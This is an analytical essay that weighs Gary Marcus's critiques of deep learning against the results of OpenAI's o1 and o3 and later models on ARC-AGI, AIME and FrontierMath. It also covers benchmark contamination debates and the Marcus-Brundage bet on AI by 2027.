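# Gary Marcus on o1, o3 and ARC-AGI: is the wall still standing?

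## What Marcus claimed, from the 2022 essay to OpenAI's o1

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples and underlies nearly all current AI. In March 2022 the magazine Nautilus published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Its title became famous, largely because so many people in the industry mocked it. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus recalled Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

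In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. That December a preview of its successor, o3, scored between 75% and 87% on a puzzle test that AI had done poorly on for five years, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. Marcus did not accept that either model refuted his argument. In November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he still listed the unreliability of language models among the warnings that had proved correct.

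The dispute has lasted partly because the essay's title, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", sounds like a forecast that progress will stop, while the essay itself contains several narrower arguments. A result can weaken one of those arguments without affecting another.

### Four claims in one essay

Marcus's main target was scaling, which meant improving a neural network by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data and computing power, without changing its basic design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported "scaling laws" for language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. These are power laws of roughly the form L = aC^(−b), where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the error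 by the same factor. If that factor were 0.9, an error of 100 would fall to 90, then 81, then about 73, with each step requiring ten times as much computing power as the last.

Marcus objected that predicting words is a poor proxy for comprehension, so prediction error could keep falling without comprehension improving. He also argued that the scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips that arguably began to slow in the 2010s. He pointed to a DeepMind report in which models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and to a Google paper that found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. His scaling claim is that scaling alone gives diminishing returns and will not produce general intelligence.

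"Diminishing returns" is ambiguous here, because Kaplan's power law already predicts slower gains per dollar. A model that differs from its predecessor only in size and data would count against Marcus if its reasoning and truthfulness kept improving along with its word prediction.

Marcus's claim about novelty is older than the essay. He argues that neural networks interpolate well between examples they have seen but "frequently stumble when confronted with novelty". He has cited a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road. He has also cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a program built purely from hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. In a 2025 newspaper column, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he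 described a network that learned a simple arithmetic task from even numbers and failed on odd ones. Refuting the claim would require showing that a network can solve problems that differ in kind from its training data, which is hard when companies keep that data secret.

His remedy was symbol manipulation, the kind of processing that ordinary software does. A program that computes x = y + 2 works for any y, including values it has never been given, because the rule applies to the variable and doesn't depend on similarity to past cases. Marcus wanted to combine this with deep learning and wrote that such hybrid AI "seems the best way forward". He cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which paired neural networks with a classical tree search. The hybrid claim is that further progress needs symbol manipulation alongside deep learning. A neural network that reached general competence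 with no rules, code or search around it would count against this claim, although people can disagree about what counts as part of the network.

Marcus's last claim is that deep learning systems will stay too unreliable to trust in open-ended, real-world use. He wrote that deep learning is "at its best when all we need are rough-ready results". An error is harmless when an iPhone mislabels a photo of a rabbit, but it can kill someone when a radiology system or driverless car makes it. GPT-3, given a story about a thirsty person who mixes a little grape juice into cranberry juice, continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Benchmark scores are only weak evidence for or against this claim. The evidence against it would be long use in messy conditions, with errors no more frequent or serious than a competent person's.

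### Hedges, and the missing threshold

The 2022 essay is much more careful than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that the field was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He did not specify a date by which progress would slow, a score that networks would fail to reach, or a model size at which scaling would stop working.

Three months later, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, Marcus put the probability that AI needed a new paradigm at 90% and the probability that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%. Alexander's estimates were 60% and 34%. Marcus gave existing types of neural network a less than 20% chance of reaching general intelligence through scaling alone. He said he would post a video admitting that he had been wrong if a future "GPT-10", the same as GPT-3 only bigger,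 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

The same post comes closest to defining the wall. A study by 442 authors had found that some abilities improved with model size and others did not, and Marcus commented, "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'." On that reading, a wall exists as long as any important ability fails to improve with size, regardless of progress elsewhere, which makes the thesis easier to defend but less interesting. The probabilities are a better guide to what he was committed to.

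### 2024: from report card to "diminishing returns"

On the essay's second anniversary, Marcus reviewed it line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked most of it "still true", with a few items open or pending. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", naming GPT-4 among other systems, but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He would change little beyond the examples, apart from "slightly softening the title" to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them. Softening the title is a real concession, since he guessed that few people had read past it.

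A month later, Marcus made a stronger empirical claim in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted the scores of OpenAI's large language models (LLMs) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores jumped hugely from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but rose only a little with GPT-4 Turbo, thirteen months after GPT-4. Because a score in the eighties has little room left to rise, he also looked at the New York Times word puzzle Connections, where the models had plenty of room to improve, and found the same pattern. He wrote that the wall from his 2022 essay "may finally be approaching".

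The two graphs are weak evidence because each ends in one small step, and Marcus called the first tentative. OpenAI had not said how much data or computing power went into GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, so the flat stretch could mean that scaling had stopped working or that OpenAI had not yet scaled up much further.

### o1 and a second way to spend computing power

Until 2024, most of the computing power behind a language model went into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A pretrained model can answer a question immediately, in roughly the way it would continue a sentence. A reasoning model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems, writing out intermediate steps, and training makes the approaches that earn a reward more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to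 break hard steps into simpler ones, recognize its mistakes and try other approaches. OpenAI did not publish the details. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle test, guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the rewards came from automatic checks in mathematics and code, and from human labels elsewhere.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also use more computing power on a harder question. Computing power used while the model answers, rather than during training, is called test-time compute. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose with both training and test-time compute. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of, say, ten percentage points required multiplying the compute by about the same factor.

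The most striking result came from AIME, a competition for the strongest US high-school mathematics students, with 15 problems that have whole-number answers. OpenAI reported the model's accuracy on the 2024 exams in two ways. One score used a single answer to each problem, and the other used a majority vote, meaning the most common of 64 answers.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
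| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI gives GPT-4o an average of 12%. With 1,000 answers per problem and a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%. But the most important comparison is between GPT-4o's 64 attempts and o1's one. Sampling more answers from GPT-4o added about four points, while the new training, with the long reasoning it made possible, added about 65.

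Marcus responded briefly on the day, repeating his usual caution that language models are not general intelligence. He then wrote that he wished he had added a point about synthetic data, which is machine-generated training examples. o1 seemed to depend heavily on such data, which is easier to produce in some domains, like parts of mathematics, than in others. By contrast, *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, called o1 "easily the biggest jump in reasoning capabilities since the original GPT-4".

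These two judgements are compatible, and OpenAI's figures partly support Marcus's point. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1's single-answer accuracy was 33 points higher than GPT-4o's in physics but less than 8 points higher in biology. Human graders preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

o1 is awkward for the scaling claim. A bigger GPT-4o did not produce these gains; a new stage of training did, which is the sort of thing Marcus had said would be necessary. Yet reinforcement learning on a neural network is still deep learning, and more computing power still made it better. Anyone who took the 2022 title literally would have expected neither.

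### "CONFIRMED"

In November 2024, Marcus declared victory in *CONFIRMED*, announcing that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. He defined scaling as adding data and compute "without making fundamental architectural changes." As evidence, he cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said on a podcast that the industry was buying more chips at the same rate without getting the same improvement in intelligence. He also cited Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, who had written that OpenAI's unreleased model Orion showed GPT improvements slowing down.

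*Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an article that month in the newsletter Obsolete, described the reporting in more detail. OpenAI employees had told The Information that Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an influential believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The article points out that Sutskever by then ran a smaller rival with less money to spend on scaling. No measurements were published to support these accounts, so "confirmed" was too strong. Still, several insiders were now describing the slowdown that Marcus had argued for in April.

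They described a slowdown in pretraining. The Obsolete article drew this distinction and named o1 as a possible way forward even if pretraining had stalled. Marcus did not discuss o1 in the November post, but in his February 2025 commentary he agreed that test-time compute was "the next big thing" and would help for a while on some kinds of problem. He doubted that it would go far beyond mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, and he noted that the new systems still made things up.

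### The lists of failures

For years, Marcus's most visible method has been to ask new models simple questions and publish their mistakes. In *My Bet*, from June 2022, Alexander retested some of these published failures. He gave a recent version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests, and it got between five and seven right. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version scored four and a half. In case OpenAI had patched the published examples, he also tried questions similar to those on the first list. Alexander said that none of this proved Marcus wrong about intelligence, but he argued that failures that disappear within a year or two cannot be evidence of a permanent limit.

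In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that some of his examples had been fixed but "the general problems have not", since he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could still easily break every new model. He offered to bet that they would break GPT-4 within a day. Davis fairly objected that Alexander had retested only the questions the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer one had begun to fail. Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he explained that he also thought GPT-4 would make mistakes, and asked why the improvement from each model to the next should stop short of human level. Marcus answered that the models lacked any internal model of the world, and that more text would not give them one.

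The argument came back in February 2025 with Marcus's *ChatGPT in Shambles*. He had asked ChatGPT for a table of US states by income and population, and it left out more than half of the states. ChatGPT then miscounted the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Marcus said in the post that he had used the free version. A critic pointed out that this meant GPT-4o, a model from the previous May with no reasoning training, when o1 was available for $20 a month. The critic asked o1 Marcus's questions about the states, and had it count vowels in state names instead of province names. It listed all fifty states and made none of the mistakes. The critic also noted that GPT-4 had already solved most of an earlier list of fifteen problems that GPT-3 had failed.

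The table of states was no evidence about the limits of AI in 2025, because a better model was already on sale. It was some evidence about reliability, since OpenAI offered the free version to the public. Marcus's 2022 reply addresses the general criticism but not his choice of model. More fundamentally, the lists are weak evidence for either side, because Marcus picked the questions after seeing what failed and nobody outside the companies knew what was in the training data.

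### A test built for novelty

The novelty claim needs problems that someone fixed in advance and kept away from the models. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had published a candidate in 2019: the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours, as Chollet and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2*. The files store colours as digits. Here is an invented task in that format, with 0 for an empty cell:

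```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
input     output      input     output      input     answer
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 0 0 2   0 0 0 0     0 0 6 6   0 0 8 8
0 1 1 0   0 3 3 0     0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 0 0 6   0 0 0 8
0 1 0 0   0 3 0 0     4 4 4 0   2 2 2 0     0 0 0 6   0 0 0 8
0 0 0 3   0 0 0 0     0 4 0 0   0 2 0 0     8 0 0 0   0 0 0 0
```

In the first demonstration, a shape of colour 1 stays in place but changes to colour 3, and the lone cell of colour 3 disappears. In the second, the shape changes to colour 2, so the rule can't be to paint every shape 3. Both times the shape takes the lone cell's colour, so the rule is to recolour the shape to match the lone cell and erase that cell. In the test, the shape of colour 6 therefore becomes 8 and the corner empties. Copying from the demonstrations fails because neither 6 nor 8 appears in them and the lone cell is in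 a different corner. ARC Prize requires the answer to match in every cell, so an answer with one wrong colour scores nothing.

Each task has its own rule, which limits how much practice on old tasks can help. Because practice may still help somewhat, the tasks are split into separate sets. The public training set has 400 easier tasks that teach the format. The public evaluation set has 400 harder ones, but anyone can download them, so they may end up in a model's training data. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported signs that the public evaluation set was easier than the hidden set used for its competition, and listed such contamination as one possible reason.

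In mid-2024 ARC Prize added a semi-private set of 100 tasks to verify the scores of commercial models. These tasks are not on the public internet, but the companies' servers receive them during a test. ARC Prize therefore asks the companies to agree to retain no data, and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage.

On this test o1 looked much less impressive than on AIME. ARC Prize measured o1-preview at 21.2% on the public evaluation set and 18% on the semi-private set, against 9% and 5% for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked o1's reasoning training, scored 21% and 14% in about a tenth of the time. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 candidate programs for each task and running them against the demonstrations. Marcus had been recommending something close to this combination of a neural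 network and executable code.

ARC Prize's explanation of the gap was also close to the novelty claim. It suggested that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising patterns of reasoning. Such a system would do well wherever a familiar pattern fits but still struggle with problems that need a new one.

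## The o3 results of December 2024 and what the released model scored

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, three months after o1. The public could not use the model yet, but OpenAI had invited ARC Prize to test it on ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, presented the scores during the livestream. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes two runs on the 100 semi-private tasks. OpenAI chose the level of computing power for each run, and the model produced 6 samples (separate attempts) per task in one and 1,024 in the other. This version, o3-preview, differs from the o3 that OpenAI released the following April.

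| Model | Score on the semi-private set |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% |
| o1, high effort | 32% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |

The figures for the two older models come from a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, reprinted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). Knoop also put o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, at about 50%.

The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power as the smaller one and scored 11.8 points higher. Since 172 is about 2^7.4, each doubling added roughly 11.8 / 7.4 ≈ 1.6 points. According to ARC Prize, the model produced 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over 600 samples in the smaller run and 5.7 billion over 102,400 samples in the larger one. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing power went into more attempts of about the same average length. Most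 of the improvement over o1 was already there in the smaller run, which made six attempts per task.

ARC Prize now estimates the cost at $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. It had paid people roughly $5 per task. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize based its estimates on other models' prices, and it has revised them twice. The estimate for the larger run rose from around $3,000 per task to perhaps $30,000 in March 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The current figure, from December 2025, uses the price of o3-pro.

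### Chollet's reading

Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough", but he also made a point close to Marcus's claim about scaling. Over four years, larger GPT models had raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from 0% to 5%, and Chollet concluded that training a bigger version of the same design on more data was not enough. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote.

In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small "programs" for transforming text and applies whichever one fits the prompt, but cannot build a new one when a task requires it. He guessed that o3 could, by searching through many possible chains of reasoning while another model rated how promising they were, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. o3's "programs" would be instructions in ordinary language, which a computer can't run to check the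 result, so the model rating them might make mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

Chollet said that this was speculation, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave a simpler account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes McAleese in *o3, Oh My* as calling o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and saying that o3 came from scaling up that training. On either account, a larger GPT-4 would not have achieved o3's results. If McAleese was right, o3 is mixed evidence on the scaling claim, as o1 was.

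Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected its score to fall below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would get over 95%. The released o3 scored about 3% on that test.

The researcher Mike Bober-Irizar, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, had a more modest explanation. Language models do much worse on ARC tasks with larger grids, while people don't. When Bober-Irizar enlarged the grids without changing the solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer tasks. Perhaps o3 was the first model that could read the grids reliably. If so, its jump in score was less of an advance in reasoning, but the earlier models' failures were also weaker evidence that they couldn't cope with novelty.

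### The mathematics scores

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 83.3% for o1 using majority vote (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). That is 29 of the 30 problems on that year's two exams, up from 25, so AIME had very little room left to measure further progress.

FrontierMath was a much harder test. Epoch AI, a research institute, had launched it in November 2024 with unpublished problems that ranged from the level of the hardest student competitions to research mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, but OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2%. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said this came about a year ahead of his median forecast.

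### Marcus's objections

The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus called the best results "truly impressive" but objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show and that almost nobody outside the company had tested the model. On 22 December, he added more specific complaints about the ARC result in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*.

Marcus objected mainly to OpenAI's having trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, about 300 tasks. He argued that viewers would think the model had taken the test without practice, as a person would, and that someone should have tested a version without this training. Rhythm Garg of OpenAI replied that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the team had done no extra tuning for particular subjects on the final model. Marcus accepted that the test had followed ARC Prize's rules.

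The model could have learned the usual kinds of transformation from the practice tasks, though not the answers themselves. Chollet acknowledged in his post that ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without this training, so nobody could tell how much the practice had helped. Marcus was right that this experiment was missing. But he went too far when he wrote that nothing in the presentation suggested progress on the problem of novelty he had long raised, because a score of 75.7% on the semi-private tasks was evidence of such progress, though not conclusive.

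Marcus also objected that the charts left out rival systems, especially one from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, which he placed halfway between o1 and o3. The MIT system uses test-time training, which means it briefly retrains a small model before answering each puzzle. It makes practice puzzles from the demonstrations by holding one out as a test and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reported that this raised a small model's accuracy from 5% to 29% on 80 tasks. The best full system in the paper reached 61.9%, but on the public evaluation set, so its score is not comparable with o3-preview's 75.7%.

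ARC Prize tested a joint system submitted by MIT and Cornell researchers and another submitted by Jeremy Berman on both sets, which allows a like-for-like comparison. Berman's system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 small Python programs per task, then kept and varied those that best fitted the demonstrations.

| System | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and Cornell | 47.5% | 62.8% |
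| Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | 82.8% |

On the semi-private set, the MIT and Cornell system scored about a third of the way from o1 to o3-preview, and Berman's scored halfway. Marcus had a point, because the chart on the stream showed only OpenAI's models. It had o3-preview 44 points ahead of o1, but o3-preview led the best published system by 22.

But those rivals were specialized systems, and the MIT and Cornell team had trained theirs on 400,000 synthetic ARC tasks, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3-preview had trained on 300 ARC tasks and got a plain prompt asking it to find the common rule. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) treats a gap of more than ten points between scores on the two sets as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system has adapted too closely to tasks it has seen. o3-preview passed this check with a gap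 of about 7 points, while the MIT and Cornell system had a gap of about 15.

ARC Prize supplied a better reason to discount the ARC result. Chollet mentioned that a large combination of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on another hidden set of 100 tasks. Earlier that month, ARC Prize (2024) had pointed out that teams using brute-force program search had together solved 49% of the same set in 2020. So a high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not require general intelligence, or even much reasoning.

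Marcus cited an estimate that the most accurate version of o3 cost about 1,000 times as much as paying people online to do the tasks. By ARC Prize's current figures, the larger run cost roughly 900 times as much, but the smaller run, which achieved most of the gain, cost only 5 times as much. Chollet agreed that o3 was not yet economical and expected costs to fall quickly. Cost is a fair objection to o3 as a product, but it has little to do with whether neural networks can solve new problems. It matters more to how far extra spending can raise scores. If each doubling of spending had kept adding 1.6 points, getting from 87.5% to 100% would have cost around $1 million per task.

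Marcus's last objection, that he saw "zero evidence that o3 could work reliably in open-ended domains", has held up best. The demonstration was nearly all mathematics, coding and puzzles, where developers can generate practice problems in bulk. OpenAI also showed a score of 87.7% on PhD-level science questions, but those were multiple choice. Marcus also argued that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it were robust across most problems, but a product name is weak evidence of a model's abilities.

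When OpenAI released o3 the next spring, its own tests gave Marcus some support. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly, up from 47% for o1, but made up answers 33% of the time, up from 16%, which is a serious defect for anyone relying on its answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones.

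### A bet on 2027

On 30 December Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges that both accept will decide. The systems may be partly tailored to each task at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work.

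Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require expert skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The two men later narrowed the proof task to 20 papers that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and the AI must get all 20 right.

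Even if AI manages the first six, Brundage still needs two of the last four. That helps explain why, in early January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The bet has a little over a year left to run.

### Who had seen FrontierMath

McAleese had presented ARC and FrontierMath as test sets "strongly guaranteed" to be free of contamination. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the problems. Besiroglu apologised, as Fortune (2025) reported, and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions.

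Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for those to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch was still finalising that set and would give OpenAI only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch admitted that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors, without naming OpenAI, that an AI company was paying.

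OpenAI's access to the data doesn't prove that the company used it, and OpenAI has denied using it to guide the development of o1 or o3. But OpenAI ran the December test itself and had the answers to most of the problems, so the 25.2% is much weaker evidence than the ARC scores, which an outside organisation measured.

Epoch's own tests then produced much lower scores. OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, at high effort and with a tool for running Python code, but Epoch got 11%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released o3 and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*.

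Marcus called the o3-mini gap "a very bad look", but the o3 gap, at least, has a fairly innocent explanation. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's Mark Chen had said on the stream that the result above 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matches Epoch's. But most people remembered the 25%, and customers could not buy a model that reached it.

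All these percentages are also less exact than they look, because 42% of the problems had errors that Epoch corrected in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private set. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort the model returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort it returned only 37, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard. The model got 82% of those 37 right, but it was right more often on the tasks it answered first, so a complete run would probably have scored lower.

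In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus wrote that the "crown jewel" of the demonstration had failed to hold up and that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. He gave the medium score as 56%, but ARC Prize published 53%, a difference that doesn't affect his argument. He may have seen an early partial count, since leaving out the seven unanswered tasks would give about 57%.

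The comparison with Theranos is unfair. ARC Prize ran the December test itself, on tasks it controlled, and the released model's lower score in April does not show that the December score was wrong. A replication would need the same model and the same conditions, and the April test had neither. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less test-time compute. It also had no direct training on ARC tasks, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely.

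Marcus had a stronger case when he wrote that none of the models OpenAI was then selling as o3 could reliably do what the livestream had shown. OpenAI had promoted one system and released a weaker one under the same name, so a customer who had seen the demonstration could reasonably feel misled.

Marcus was wrong, however, in his comparison with MIT. He suggested that MIT's best score, 61%, was arguably better than the released o3's, "if the measures are the same". The measures differ, because MIT's 61% comes from the public set. On the semi-private set, the MIT and Cornell system scored 47.5%, while the released o3, which was not built for ARC, scored 53%.

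The April result is also the closest thing to the experiment Marcus had asked for in December. At medium effort, o1 had scored 31%, and the released o3 scored 53% with no direct ARC training, so practice on ARC tasks cannot easily explain the whole improvement. The lack of that training may explain part of the drop from o3-preview's 75.7%, but OpenAI had also changed the model and cut its computing power, and no published test separates the effects of the three changes.

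## ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics from March 2025 to December 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3-preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The new benchmark kept the grid format but made the tasks harder. Most of the older tasks use a single transformation, such as objects falling to the bottom of the grid, that people can often see at a glance. Chollet and colleagues explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that they wanted every new task to require some deliberate thought and tried to leave out tasks that could be solved by brute-force search.

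Some of the new tasks involve several rules at once. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Other tasks have rules that depend on context. In one of these, shapes stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. AI systems had particular trouble with symbols whose meaning is defined only within the task. One grid contains a key of coloured rectangles with holes in them. If the blue rectangle has two holes, the solver must paint every shape with two holes blue.

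ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people. Each task in the final test was solved by at least two people within two attempts, but the average tester solved only 66% of the tasks they tried. A human score of 100% therefore describes a group's combined results, and an AI that scores 70% has passed the average tester. People's experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles made no clear difference to their results.

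### o3 at 2.9%

Chollet had forecast that o3 would score under 30%. In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the released model at medium effort, and it scored 2.9% at a cost of $2.52 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as noise.

o3's low score on ARC-AGI-2 looked like strong support for Marcus's novelty claim. The model had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, but it lost nearly all of that when the puzzles combined simple operations in unfamiliar ways. People had to think harder about the new tasks, taking 2.7 minutes on average, but they could still do most of them. If o3 had learned a general skill of finding rules, more of it should have carried over.

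However, other kinds of systems did just as badly. The winner of the 2020 ARC contest, which searched through possible programs and used no neural network, scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2024 winner scored 56% and 2.5%. ARC-AGI-2 was too hard for every existing method, so o3's failure was poor evidence of a weakness specific to neural networks.

### From 3% to 96%

The scores then rose very quickly. Those from July 2026 onward in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

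| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium effort | 2.9% |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | about 16% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 85.0% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

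The best models passed the average human tester some time between December 2025 and February 2026, less than a year after o3's near-zero score.

The companies could have got hold of the answers, because the tasks behind these scores are only semi-private and pass through the companies' servers during testing. ARC Prize's annual contest is a better check. Contestants submit programs that run offline, on a separate set of tasks that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as fully private. The contest also limits what the programs can cost to run, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

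The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24.03%. It had trained a fairly small model (4 billion parameters) on synthetic puzzles, and the model trained further on each task during the test. ARC Prize published the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed ARC Prize's 85% target. Leaked answers are not a plausible explanation for this rise.

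Practice on the format is a more plausible explanation. Contestants build their systems for ARC tasks and little else. One model with only 76 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of GPT-2, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, twelve times o3's score, though nobody would call it generally intelligent. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore shows that a system can find unfamiliar rules in coloured grids, but not that it can do the same elsewhere, which the next test was meant to measure.

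### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small video games. At each step the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out by trial and error what the objects are, what the actions do and what the goal is, and then plan how to reach it.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a model gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. If the median player finishes a level in 40 actions, a model that also takes 40 gets full marks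 for that level, and one that takes 200 gets less.

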